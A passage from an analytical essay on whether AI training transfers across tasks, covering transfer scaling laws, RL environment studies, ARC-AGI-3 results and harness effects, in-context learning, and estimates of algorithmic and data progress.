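Ordinary web text contains some Python, so part of this apparent transfer could have come from training on Python directly. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the models' earlier performance had come entirely from Python already in the text, the addition would have doubled the amount of Python they had effectively trained on. That amount rose 4.5-fold, and Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the effect was transfer.

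The test rules out that simple explanation, but it leaves another. The calculation would give the same result if the text contained just under 0.1% Python and learning English made each character of it as useful as three or four would otherwise be. Transfer would then be real, but it would multiply the model's experience of Python rather than replace it. If transfer worked the same way for other tasks, it would not help with those missing from the training data altogether.

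Hernandez and colleagues also found negative transfer. With over 100 million characters of Python to train on, their smallest models, which had about a million parameters, did worse if pretrained than if trained from scratch. The researchers call this "ossification" and compare it to an athlete's bad habits. They didn't try hard to fix it, and it may not affect large models.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) measured only errors in predicting Python, and warned that its formula might not hold for other subjects or for RL. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied the length of pretraining instead of the size of the model, and found that the benefit of pretraining differed considerably between several language datasets. The exponents for Python therefore don't show how well programming skill would carry over to law or sales.

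### Practice in a single environment

Companies now get many of their gains from RL, but the evidence that RL training transfers to other tasks is less favourable. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, in one text-based environment and tested it in others. In ALFWorld, the model does household chores by typing commands such as "open fridge". In SciWorld, it does similar tasks in a laboratory, with more tools and longer procedures. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the model has to find a product that fits a description, and Sokoban is a puzzle where it has to push a box across a grid without getting it stuck.

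The table gives success rates in per cent for a version of the model that had already had some supervised training.

| Environment practised | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

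Practice raised success in the practised environment every time and lowered it in every other one. The similarity of two environments didn't prevent this. Household practice cut the model's success in the laboratory from 18% to 10%, which was worse than the effect of practising box-pushing. (The paper elsewhere gives 17.8% for WebShop after practice in ALFWorld, instead of 30.5%, which would make the loss larger.)

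These losses are partly due to forgetting. The supervised training had included expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, so three of the four columns show how well the model kept skills it had recently trained on. Only Sokoban was missing from that training, and the model's score on it fell from 14.1% to between 9% and 12%.

Liu and colleagues ran the same tests on a version without the supervised stage, which had only had brief RL training in WebShop. Its success rate at Sokoban barely changed after practice in ALFWorld or WebShop, going from 12.5% to 14.0% and 12.8% respectively. But after practice in Sokoban, its success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, whereas the version with supervised training lost only about four points. The supervised stage, which Liu and colleagues liken to the "mid-training" that developers do between pretraining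 and RL, therefore helped the model keep its skills in the environments it covered but made it more likely to lose its skill in the one it left out. A company that prepares a model thoroughly for a list of common jobs might make it worse at learning or retaining other jobs.

Training on Sokoban and SciWorld harmed performance on other tasks the least. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model has to read at each step, measured in characters, and how much planning a task takes, measured by the average number of steps in an attempt. Realism didn't seem to matter, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less harm than training on simulated housework. Sokoban kept its advantage when they doubled the training, by which point the model had improved more at Sokoban than copies trained on housework or shopping had at those tasks.

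Four environments are too few to establish either explanation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and ALFWorld's attempts were only about two steps shorter on average than Sokoban's. So they tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model read during practice, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. Averaged over the 15 combinations they tested, ordinary practice lowered success in unpractised environments from 23.2% to 16.4%. With the added details, success fell only to 19.2%, which recovered about 40% of the loss. The model ended up better than it started in only one of the 15 combinations.

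Letting the model reason in words before each action also reduced how much ability it lost in other environments. The paper describes several ways to limit this loss, but it gives little evidence that practice in one environment teaches a skill useful in another.

It is weaker evidence about what a leading company would see. The model was small, came out in 2024 and was trained in one environment at a time, while companies train on many together. The experiments described earlier, which used larger collections of environments, found gains on unfamiliar tasks. How new any of these environments were to the model is also unclear. Three of the tests had been public for two or three years when Meta released the model, and its pretraining text may have described them. After only a short period of RL in WebShop and none in ALFWorld, the model could already do a quarter of ALFWorld's household tasks.

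### Learning to predict the environment

Alibaba's Qwen team got a much better result by training on a different skill. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained language models as world models for software, which predict what a computer will return after an agent acts. If the agent types a command into a terminal (a text window for controlling a computer), the model has to write what the terminal would display. The team used RL to train a 35-billion-parameter model on terminal predictions alone, then tested its predictions in three other areas.

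| Type of prediction | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (practised) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Use of other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The gains in search and software were about four-fifths as large as the gain in the practised area. The team thinks the model learned general facts about how computers behave, such as how one error leads to another. However, the scores are another AI model's marks out of 100 for the quality of the predictions, not counts of completed tasks. The practice and the test used the same five-part marking scheme, and the gains elsewhere appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very quick for learning how computers work. The model may largely have learned how to present a prediction that earns good marks, which would help in all four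 areas.

The areas were new only to this stage of training. The starting model had already gone through general supervised training, and the team says that its records from training earlier models cover all of these areas. The experiment probably shows that practice in one area can help a model use knowledge it already has about another.

A second experiment is more informative because it tested actions. The team trained the model only on prediction, with no tools to use and no tasks to complete, then tested it on real tasks without further training. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a terminal, and from 42.2% to 47.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Scores also rose on three tests that the team considers outside the training domains. Two of them, which involve everyday digital work such as sorting email and scheduling,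 went from 53.6 to 64.9 and from 39.8 to 49.4. The third, a test of calling software functions, went from 62.3 to 71.3, though the training had included predicting the results of tool calls, a closely related skill.

The model's written reasoning suggests that the training helped by improving its predictions of how systems would behave. In one task it had to set up a mailing list, and the mail server kept rejecting an address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would work out where to send a message before checking that the recipient existed, and it tried one useless setting after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted the order correctly and changed the right setting. Across Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of such predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

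This is the best evidence here that training on one kind of task can improve performance on another, since predicting a response is quite different from carrying out a long task. But *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares the trained model only with the same model before this training. Training a second copy for the same amount on mathematics, say, would have shown whether the improvement came from learning to predict computers' responses or whether more RL of almost any kind would have helped.

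The team also used its world model as a simulated environment for training other models. It created 1,000 fictional settings for web searches, with invented facts that a model couldn't know from pretraining. A model trained in these settings improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, which involves collecting information from the real web. An identical model trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 over the same period. The simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search results, so the model trained with it learned to open the pages, while the model trained with the live engine learned to skip that step. A much larger model that started at 70.1 gained only about four points.

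Reed doubts that AI could simulate the experience it lacks, but simulated practice at web search improved performance on real searches slightly more than real practice did. However, the simulator had learned from over ten million recorded interactions with real software. Simulated practice at using software tools also barely helped until the team gave the simulator detailed instructions about what should go wrong. A company that wanted to simulate contract negotiations would have no comparable records to train a simulator on.

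### Imitation compared with trial and error

Transfer depends on the type of training as well as the subject. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One group of models imitated worked solutions written by a larger model. The other group were trained with RL and received a reward whenever their own answer was correct. Both groups started from Qwen3 models, mainly those with 4 and 14 billion parameters, and were tested on separate skills such as calculating, listing every possible case, recalling a fact and spotting an error in an argument.

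Neither RL nor imitation carried over well from mathematics to tasks such as drafting an article or a web page, though RL did less harm. Imitation produced uneven results even within mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model became about three times as good at finding errors but got worse at listing cases and at following a process step by step. The 14-billion-parameter model ended up worse at calculation than when it started.

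Both methods changed the model's parameters by almost the same total amount, so Bai and colleagues conclude that the training objective is what matters. But their comparison doesn't isolate the objective, because the imitating models learned from someone else's solutions while the RL models learned from their own. A model probably has to change its behavior more to copy another's style. Training a model to imitate its own correct solutions would separate the two explanations. The Qwen3 models' earlier training presumably also included plenty of physics, so their results on physics problems can't show that training on mathematics transfers to an unknown subject.

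A narrower form of generalisation is combining familiar parts in a new way. Someone who understands "jump twice" and "turn left" can follow "jump twice and turn left" without having heard it before. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested this with two small models on four sets of artificial commands and database questions. Every word and rule in the test had appeared in training, but the combinations were new. They trained the models by imitation, then trained some of them further with RL, rewarding exactly correct answers.

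RL did better in all 16 comparisons, though usually by only two or three points. It helped most on one test where the commands were longer than any in training. Imitation alone got Llama 3.1 8B to 11.9% on that test, and RL raised this to 18.5%, or to 23.4% with partial credit for getting some of the parts right. Even at best, the model failed more than three-quarters of the time, although the task needed no new words or rules.

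Fu and Liu also counted a question as solved if any one of several attempts was correct. By that measure, RL's advantage largely disappeared. The imitating model could often produce the right combination, but it tended to rank a familiar pattern from training first. RL mostly taught the models to choose an answer they could already find, which is useful in practice but isn't a new ability. All four datasets were public by 2021, so both models' pretraining data could have included them.

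### Why rising scores don't prove transfer

All these experiments used models well below the state of the art. Leading models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, which is another kind of evidence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports how well 14 models without the special training predict different kinds of software. Across those models, the correlation between scores for terminals and software engineering is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and the correlation between scores for terminals and web search is 0.65.

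Such a pattern would appear if training in one area improved the others. It would also appear if there were no transfer at all and some companies simply trained more in every area. Suppose a company puts amounts of training $x_A$ and $x_B$ into two areas, and that a fraction $t$ of the benefit in each carries over to the other. The scores are then

$$s_A = x_A + t\,x_B \qquad s_B = x_B + t\,x_A$$

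If each company trains equally in both areas, so that $x_A = x_B = x$, both scores equal $(1+t)\,x$. The scores are then perfectly correlated across companies whether $t$ is a half, zero or slightly negative. Measuring $t$ requires increasing $x_A$ while holding $x_B$ fixed. The controlled experiments do this, but a company selling a general-purpose product has no reason to.

The same ambiguity affects time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. If horizons grew at the same speed in programming, mathematics and office work, this could reflect a general ability or a separate, well-funded training programme in each area. Slower progress in one area would also be hard to interpret, because it might mean that skills don't transfer to that area or that its tasks are harder to score.

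*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects, gives reasons to suspect that targeted training explains rising test scores. It says that companies target popular tests and pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that look almost identical to the test questions. Leading models typically score between 0% and 5% on a new test, and soon afterwards models that may have trained on similar material score over 20%. The post argues that the same rise would be much more impressive on tests the companies had never seen. In its view, researchers solve an area when they concentrate on it, "not really by accident".

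The post describes one such accident. While building an open model called Tülu 3, its developers found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Interconnects calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could have planned it. If so, developers may benefit from transfer but can't count on it, and a forecast for a particular occupation that relies on transfer would be risky.

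But purchases of training data don't show that transfer is absent. A company would buy data for a popular test even if its model would improve on that test anyway, because the data would raise the score sooner. The most useful evidence would come from areas with no popular test and no training data for sale. If models improved steadily in those areas, in step with the areas companies do train on, that would be hard to explain without transfer.

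### Robots

Robots stand to benefit most from transfer, because physical practice can't run faster than real time and can damage the equipment. For this reason, OpenAI trained its robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube mostly in simulation. Hernandez and colleagues cite that project as one of their inspirations.

Transferring a skill between robots is harder than transferring it between pieces of software. The language-model experiments above all used text as both input and output. Even when *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulated a phone or a desktop computer, it described the screen in words. Two robots with different joints have different possible movements, so a network trained on one may not be able to control the other, just as AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go. According to Interconnects, developers can solve this by translating every movement into language or by extending the model to produce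 new kinds of output.

Interconnects also points out that parts wear and surroundings change, so a robot needs further training just to maintain its performance. DeepMind had built systems that controlled several kinds of robot or handled many different tasks, but Interconnects thought they had major limitations, and it expected RL in new physical areas to progress as slowly as robotics. It made this judgement in 2025, without measurements of how much one robot's training had helped another. But the obstacles it describes don't depend on how well language models transfer what they learn, so good transfer between terminal tasks and web searches is weak evidence that a robot's training will transfer to an unfamiliar kitchen.

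## How well current systems handle unfamiliar tasks

A model given a task it wasn't trained on has to rely on in-context learning. The best-known tests of this ability are the ARC-AGI puzzles. François Chollet introduced them in 2019, and his foundation, ARC Prize, maintains them. He intends each puzzle to be new to whoever attempts it.

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. In May 2025, models scored around 3.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, for $0.20 a puzzle. By September 2026, OpenAI's own table listed a score of 95.0%.

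### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the still puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses among the available actions without being told what they do or how to win. Each game has several levels, which keep the same basic rules but add new objects or obstacles. *VISTA* (2026) points out that players therefore have to remember what they learned on earlier levels and keep revising it. *Schema* (2026) describes three sets of games: 25 that anyone can play, 55 "semi-private" ones that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 reserved for a competition.

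The score depends on how many actions a player takes, because each action is a piece of experience with the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the count on each level with that of people playing for the first time. Suppose a game has $L$ levels and the player completes the first $k$. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the player takes $a_l$, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l\,\min\left(1.15,\ (h_l/a_l)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} w_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l}\right)$$

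where the weights $w_l$ are larger for later levels. The second term stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being quick on the early ones. Because the formula squares efficiency, a player who finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A score of 30% is therefore ambiguous. The player may have finished everything with about 1.8 times the human number of actions, or finished less than a third of the game (by weight) as efficiently as a person.

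ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, who each attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize first used the second-best of ten players as its baseline, according to The Decoder. It now uses the median among the people who completed each level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because people solved all 135, but a typical person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Players who gave up on a level earned nothing for it, and the squared penalty lowered the scores of everyone slower than the median.

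### Results since March 2026

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark was released, and the best scored 0.50% after ARC Prize rescored the results. Alberto's essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports later scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Extrapolating from these scores, he expected models to master the games by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these results use ARC Prize's standard set-up.

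ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games, because models would explore more before they understood the rules. It now says that brute-force methods do waste actions this way. But it describes a nearly "binary" pattern in leading models, which generally need about as many actions as people do once they have worked out a game's rules. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% therefore probably came mostly from working out more levels, and much less from using fewer actions on each one.

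### The harness dispute

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same semi-private games. The difference comes from the harness, the program that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model receives each turn. The Standard harness, which gave 62.7%, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave 99.9%, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets too long.

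In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to explain why the harness matters so much. The model reasons privately before each action, but the official harness discarded that reasoning once the model had acted. At the next turn, the model had its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the history could hold no more than about 42 screens.

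OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in ChatGPT. One kept the reasoning, and the other summarised the history instead of cutting it off. Sol nearly tripled its score and produced a sixth as many output tokens.

| Model and games | Reasoning discarded (%) | Reasoning kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8 | not reported |
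| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7 | 99.9 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

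The objection to the comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. Sol scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning kept, and that was on the public games, where it did better than on the semi-private ones. Astra is far ahead of Sol on either harness. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

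The 99.9% score is the better measure of learning within a session, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. A person who had to play from notes alone would presumably do much worse too. The 62.7% score is a narrower measure of how well Astra learns when it has to decide at each turn what it will need to know later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This kind of note-taking will matter on any job too long to fit into one context.

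An odd result supports the view that memory was the main obstacle. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but 17.5% with it set to "low". Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which this harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It therefore learned these games from less experience than a typical person. This contradicts any general claim that AI needs more examples than people to learn something new, although the comparison excludes the data used to train Astra.

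The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. Pressing a key takes a human tester almost no effort, while thinking uses up time in a paid session with a $5 bonus for each completed game, so it makes sense for testers to try things and see what happens. Astra can reason at length before each move, so part of its advantage comes from thinking in place of trying things. That would be valuable in work where each attempt is slow or expensive, provided that thinking can replace the attempt.

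Astra's notes give some idea of how it learns. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording for instance that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. It also wrote down rules for how objects interacted and plans for several moves ahead. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against the screen. In effect, it built a small world model of the game while playing. ARC Prize doesn't treat that test as a comparison with people because the human testers had no such tools.

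### Practice on similar games

Developers might have trained their models on games much like these. Knowledge of particular games can produce a high score without any general ability. With one hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score from April 2026 of 95.3% on the public games, when leading models scored about half a percent on their own. That entry used a harness with as much human knowledge built in as possible.

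ARC Prize doesn't release the semi-private games, so a developer can't simply publish or buy the solutions. But the 25 public games show everyone the format, and a company could build thousands more as RL environments. A semi-private game would then be a new example of a familiar kind, much as a new chess position was for AlphaZero. The fast rise in scores fits this explanation, since Interconnects observed the same jump on other tests soon after their release, but it would also fit a real improvement in learning.

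Even if developers did train on such games, the practice would have to teach a model how to discover rules, because the rules differ from one game to the next. That skill would still be useful, and it is close to what Barnett and colleagues predict from training on a wide range of environments. It is unclear how far it would transfer beyond the games. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are tightly bounded, that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that each game has a fixed goal. A new employee, by contrast, often has to deal with customers who react differently to the same offer and a manager whose goals change.

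Evidence from games outside the ARC series would help, but models may already know about similar games. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, that data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

### What the games cost

Another suspicion is that models get their scores by using enormous amounts of computation. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9%, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. A human tester cost about $13 for each game attempted, plus the bonus for completing it. Most of that fee pays for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, about one five-hundred-thousandth of Astra's cost.

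Computation doesn't explain why some of Astra's runs were better than others, though. With the Standard harness, its best run was also its cheapest, at $26,098, while the run with reasoning effort set to "none" cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper still. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. A model that retains its earlier conclusions needs less computation because it doesn't have to work them out again.

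Astra seems to be the kind of learner Greenblatt warned about, one that needs little experience but a lot of computation. At $340 a game, it would be a poor choice for a task that a person can learn in ten minutes and has to do only once, but it would be reasonable if thousands of copies could then use what it had learned.

### Whether the games reward eyesight

People may have done well at ARC-AGI-3 mainly because they see well. ARC Prize says its games rely only on "core knowledge priors", meaning very basic assumptions about the world. Experiments by Dubey and colleagues on hidden visual cues showed that such assumptions give people a large advantage. A person looking at the screen sees at once that a group of cells is an object or that a gap is a doorway, while OpenAI's models received each screen as text.

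*DiG-bench* (2026) tested this by converting five of the public games into text. The text versions kept as much of the original logic as possible but showed each situation as a short string of characters instead of a grid. People were more efficient than models on the original games, but not on the text versions. This suggests that the low scores of early 2026 understated how well models could work out unfamiliar rules.

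Five games is a small sample, and some of the original puzzles are so spatial that *DiG-bench* could reproduce their logic only roughly. The conversion also took away the format that suits people, which could close the gap between people and models by making people need more steps, even if the models did no better. So the experiment supports the claim that ARC-AGI-3 partly measured perception, but it doesn't show that people and models are equally good at learning rules. It also makes Astra's later result more impressive, since Astra used fewer actions than most of the human testers on games whose format favours people.

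### Learning a language from one book

Researchers had tested learning from the prompt on less game-like material several years earlier. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models several hundred pages of reference material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, and asked them to translate sentences. They scored each translation by its overlap with a correct one, with 100 being a perfect match. The best models scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

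In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with a grammar book and other reference material in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. But in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) found that almost all of the book's benefit came from its translated example sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. The models relied more on patterns in the examples than on the rules they had read.

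These models are old, and the finding may not hold for their successors. The same criticism also applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because a player starts without worked examples to extend. The player has to gather its own evidence by acting, then use it to decide what to do next.

### Whether the learning lasts

Models have become much better at adapting to new tasks on ARC-AGI-3, but the test covers only a short period of learning. Its 25 public games have 183 levels, about seven each, and a person spends about ten minutes on a game. By comparison, Patel's video editor had many months to learn his tastes. Astra also loses what it learned in one game before starting the next, unless someone has kept the record.

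Keeping a record of what one model learns can greatly improve another's performance. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, had GPT-5.6 write notes as it played games in the ARC-AGI-3 style, then gave the notes to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model. The notes raised the smaller model's score from 37.33 to 96.42 and cut its output from 195,000 tokens per game to 65,000. Agno suggests that firms could use an expensive model for the hard cases and give its notes to cheaper models that handle the rest.

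Agno has a commercial interest in this result because it sells this kind of system. The value of the result also depends on what the notes contain. Notes on how to investigate an unfamiliar game would help with the next one, whereas notes on where to move in a particular game are a walkthrough for that game. Both kinds can be useful at work, because much office work is repetitive. But following a walkthrough doesn't make a worker better at handling new problems, so a large gain on familiar games can't show that a model has improved at handling them.

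The test supports Zvi's answer to Patel's saxophone analogy, at least for skills that can be put into words. The rules of a small game are easy to write down, but it is less clear that notes could convey an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long. Somebody also has to maintain the notes, because a file that grows every day will eventually contain outdated advice, and the model will have to work out which parts still apply.

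The alternative is to move what a model has learned from its context into its parameters, but the same information can be less useful there. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using invented facts that could not have appeared in pretraining data, supplied either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models generally drew conclusions more flexibly from facts in the prompt. For example, a model that learns through fine-tuning that a fictional woman wrote a certain book may fail to name her when asked who wrote it. Fine-tuning did better in some cases, such as when the fact to be reversed belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge.

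Lampinen and colleagues got better results by having a model first reason about the facts in context, then adding that reasoning to the fine-tuning data. This resembles the on-policy self-distillation in Patel's scenario for the end of 2027, and it suggests that good in-context learning could lead to lasting skill. However, learning a set of facts is much easier than learning a job, and training on each week's work could still erase what the model learned in earlier weeks.

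Researchers could test for lasting skill by giving an agent the same job for several weeks, then giving new tasks from that job to both the agent and a fresh copy of the original model. The difference between their results would measure what the agent had learned. Giving the agent's notes to a second fresh copy would show how much of that learning was in the notes. Even a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't demonstrate lasting skill, because the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can use what it learned days earlier.

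## Whether training needs less data than it used to

Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Most published measurements can't test this because they track computation instead of data. A training run takes roughly $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens processed, so computation can fall while the amount of data rises. This has happened at least once, after Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Switching to smaller models and more text saved computation but used more data.

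### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually call the fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of capability "algorithmic progress". In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated its speed from over 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. They found that the required computation halved about every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of nearly 3 each year. Their 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 64 and 1.5. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes lists two other figures close to the central estimate, Amodei's guess of a factor of 4 a year and an estimate of 3 a year based on the falling price of using open models.

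Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many different tests on one scale, estimates a factor of about 6 a year, and another estimate is 16 to 60. The Rosetta Stone paper also includes a direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less computation. The savings ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper describes this check as "quite unreliable" because there were so few models to compare. Epoch AI's best guess is a factor of 10 a year when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

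The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and because models master most tests too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Some of the estimates also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make one estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The computation needed to reach a given capability has clearly fallen, probably by a factor of several each year, but more exact figures are unreliable.

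### How much of the gain is better data

Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software became 10 times more efficient each year, the later model's would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Beren Millidge's explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) is that few recent changes to algorithms have mattered much, and that better training data has mattered far more than most of them. Good data can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one's outputs, kept 97% of the larger model's capability for 3% of the training computation.

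*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Patel's website, reports an experiment that separates the effect of better text from that of better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took one publicly known recipe (the network design, the optimiser and so on) and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The article describes the two gains as mostly independent, so together they should cut computation by a factor of about 44. But it reports a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, which is only 15 times over the six years, so either the gains overlap or the measurements are rough.

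Better data in this sense can let a model reach the same score from fewer tokens without making it a better learner. The 2019 collection resembled GPT-2's training data and held about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 collection came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a classifier trained to pick out the text that helps models most. Someone therefore had to gather many more tokens than the model needs for training.

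The figure for recipes comes closer to measuring data efficiency because it holds the text fixed. The researchers looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text for each amount of computation. If that balance stayed the same, a 3.7-fold saving in computation would come from a model about 1.9 times smaller trained on about 1.9 times less text, since $\sqrt{3.7} \approx 1.9$. By this rough calculation, public recipes became about twice as data-efficient in six years, which supports Patel's doubt.

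However, the largest training runs in the experiment used $10^{19}$ operations, a tiny fraction of what leading models use, and some improvements matter more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that software improvements over about a decade made training 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of 2023's leading models, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient at $10^{16}$ operations. Most of the larger gain comes from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Epoch AI warns that the larger estimate relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. According to the article on Patel's website, many recipe changes were also valuable mainly because they stopped very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show.

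This affects the argument that automated research would cause an intelligence explosion. Forethought defines software progress as getting the same capabilities "from less compute and less data" and concludes that an explosion wouldn't require more data. But estimates of past software progress measure only the reduction in compute, and part of that reduction came from better data. To maintain the historical rate, automated researchers would have to keep finding better data too. Greenblatt thinks they could, because much of the past improvement came from testing which text helps a model, and AI could run such tests. The gains from filtering alone will eventually run out, though, because most of these collections are selected from the same archive of web pages.

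### The four-month lag of open models

Patel's inference from the four-month lag assumes that competitors can copy data through distillation but can't copy training tricks. The experiment with public recipes undermines the second assumption. Those recipes included new optimisers, ways of encoding word order and methods for keeping training stable, all of which competitors could copy without distillation because they were published.

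One would also expect a four-month lag if leading companies did keep their methods secret for a while. If software improves by a factor of 3 each year, four months of improvements are equivalent to having $3^{1/3}$, or about 1.4, times as much computation. If it improves by a factor of 10, they are equivalent to having about 2.2 times as much. A competitor that lacked every secret discovered in the past four months would be behind by that factor, whether the secrets concerned data or algorithms. The lag therefore measures how fast improvements spread and is little evidence of which kind they are. A better test would compare open models whose developers used distillation with those whose developers did not. If Patel is right, the models developed without distillation should trail by much more.

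Other evidence supports his conclusion better than this argument does, but only for pretraining. Neither the lag nor the experiment shows whether RL has become more data-efficient, and according to the article on his website, much of the progress of the past two years has come from RL.

### Getting more out of the same text

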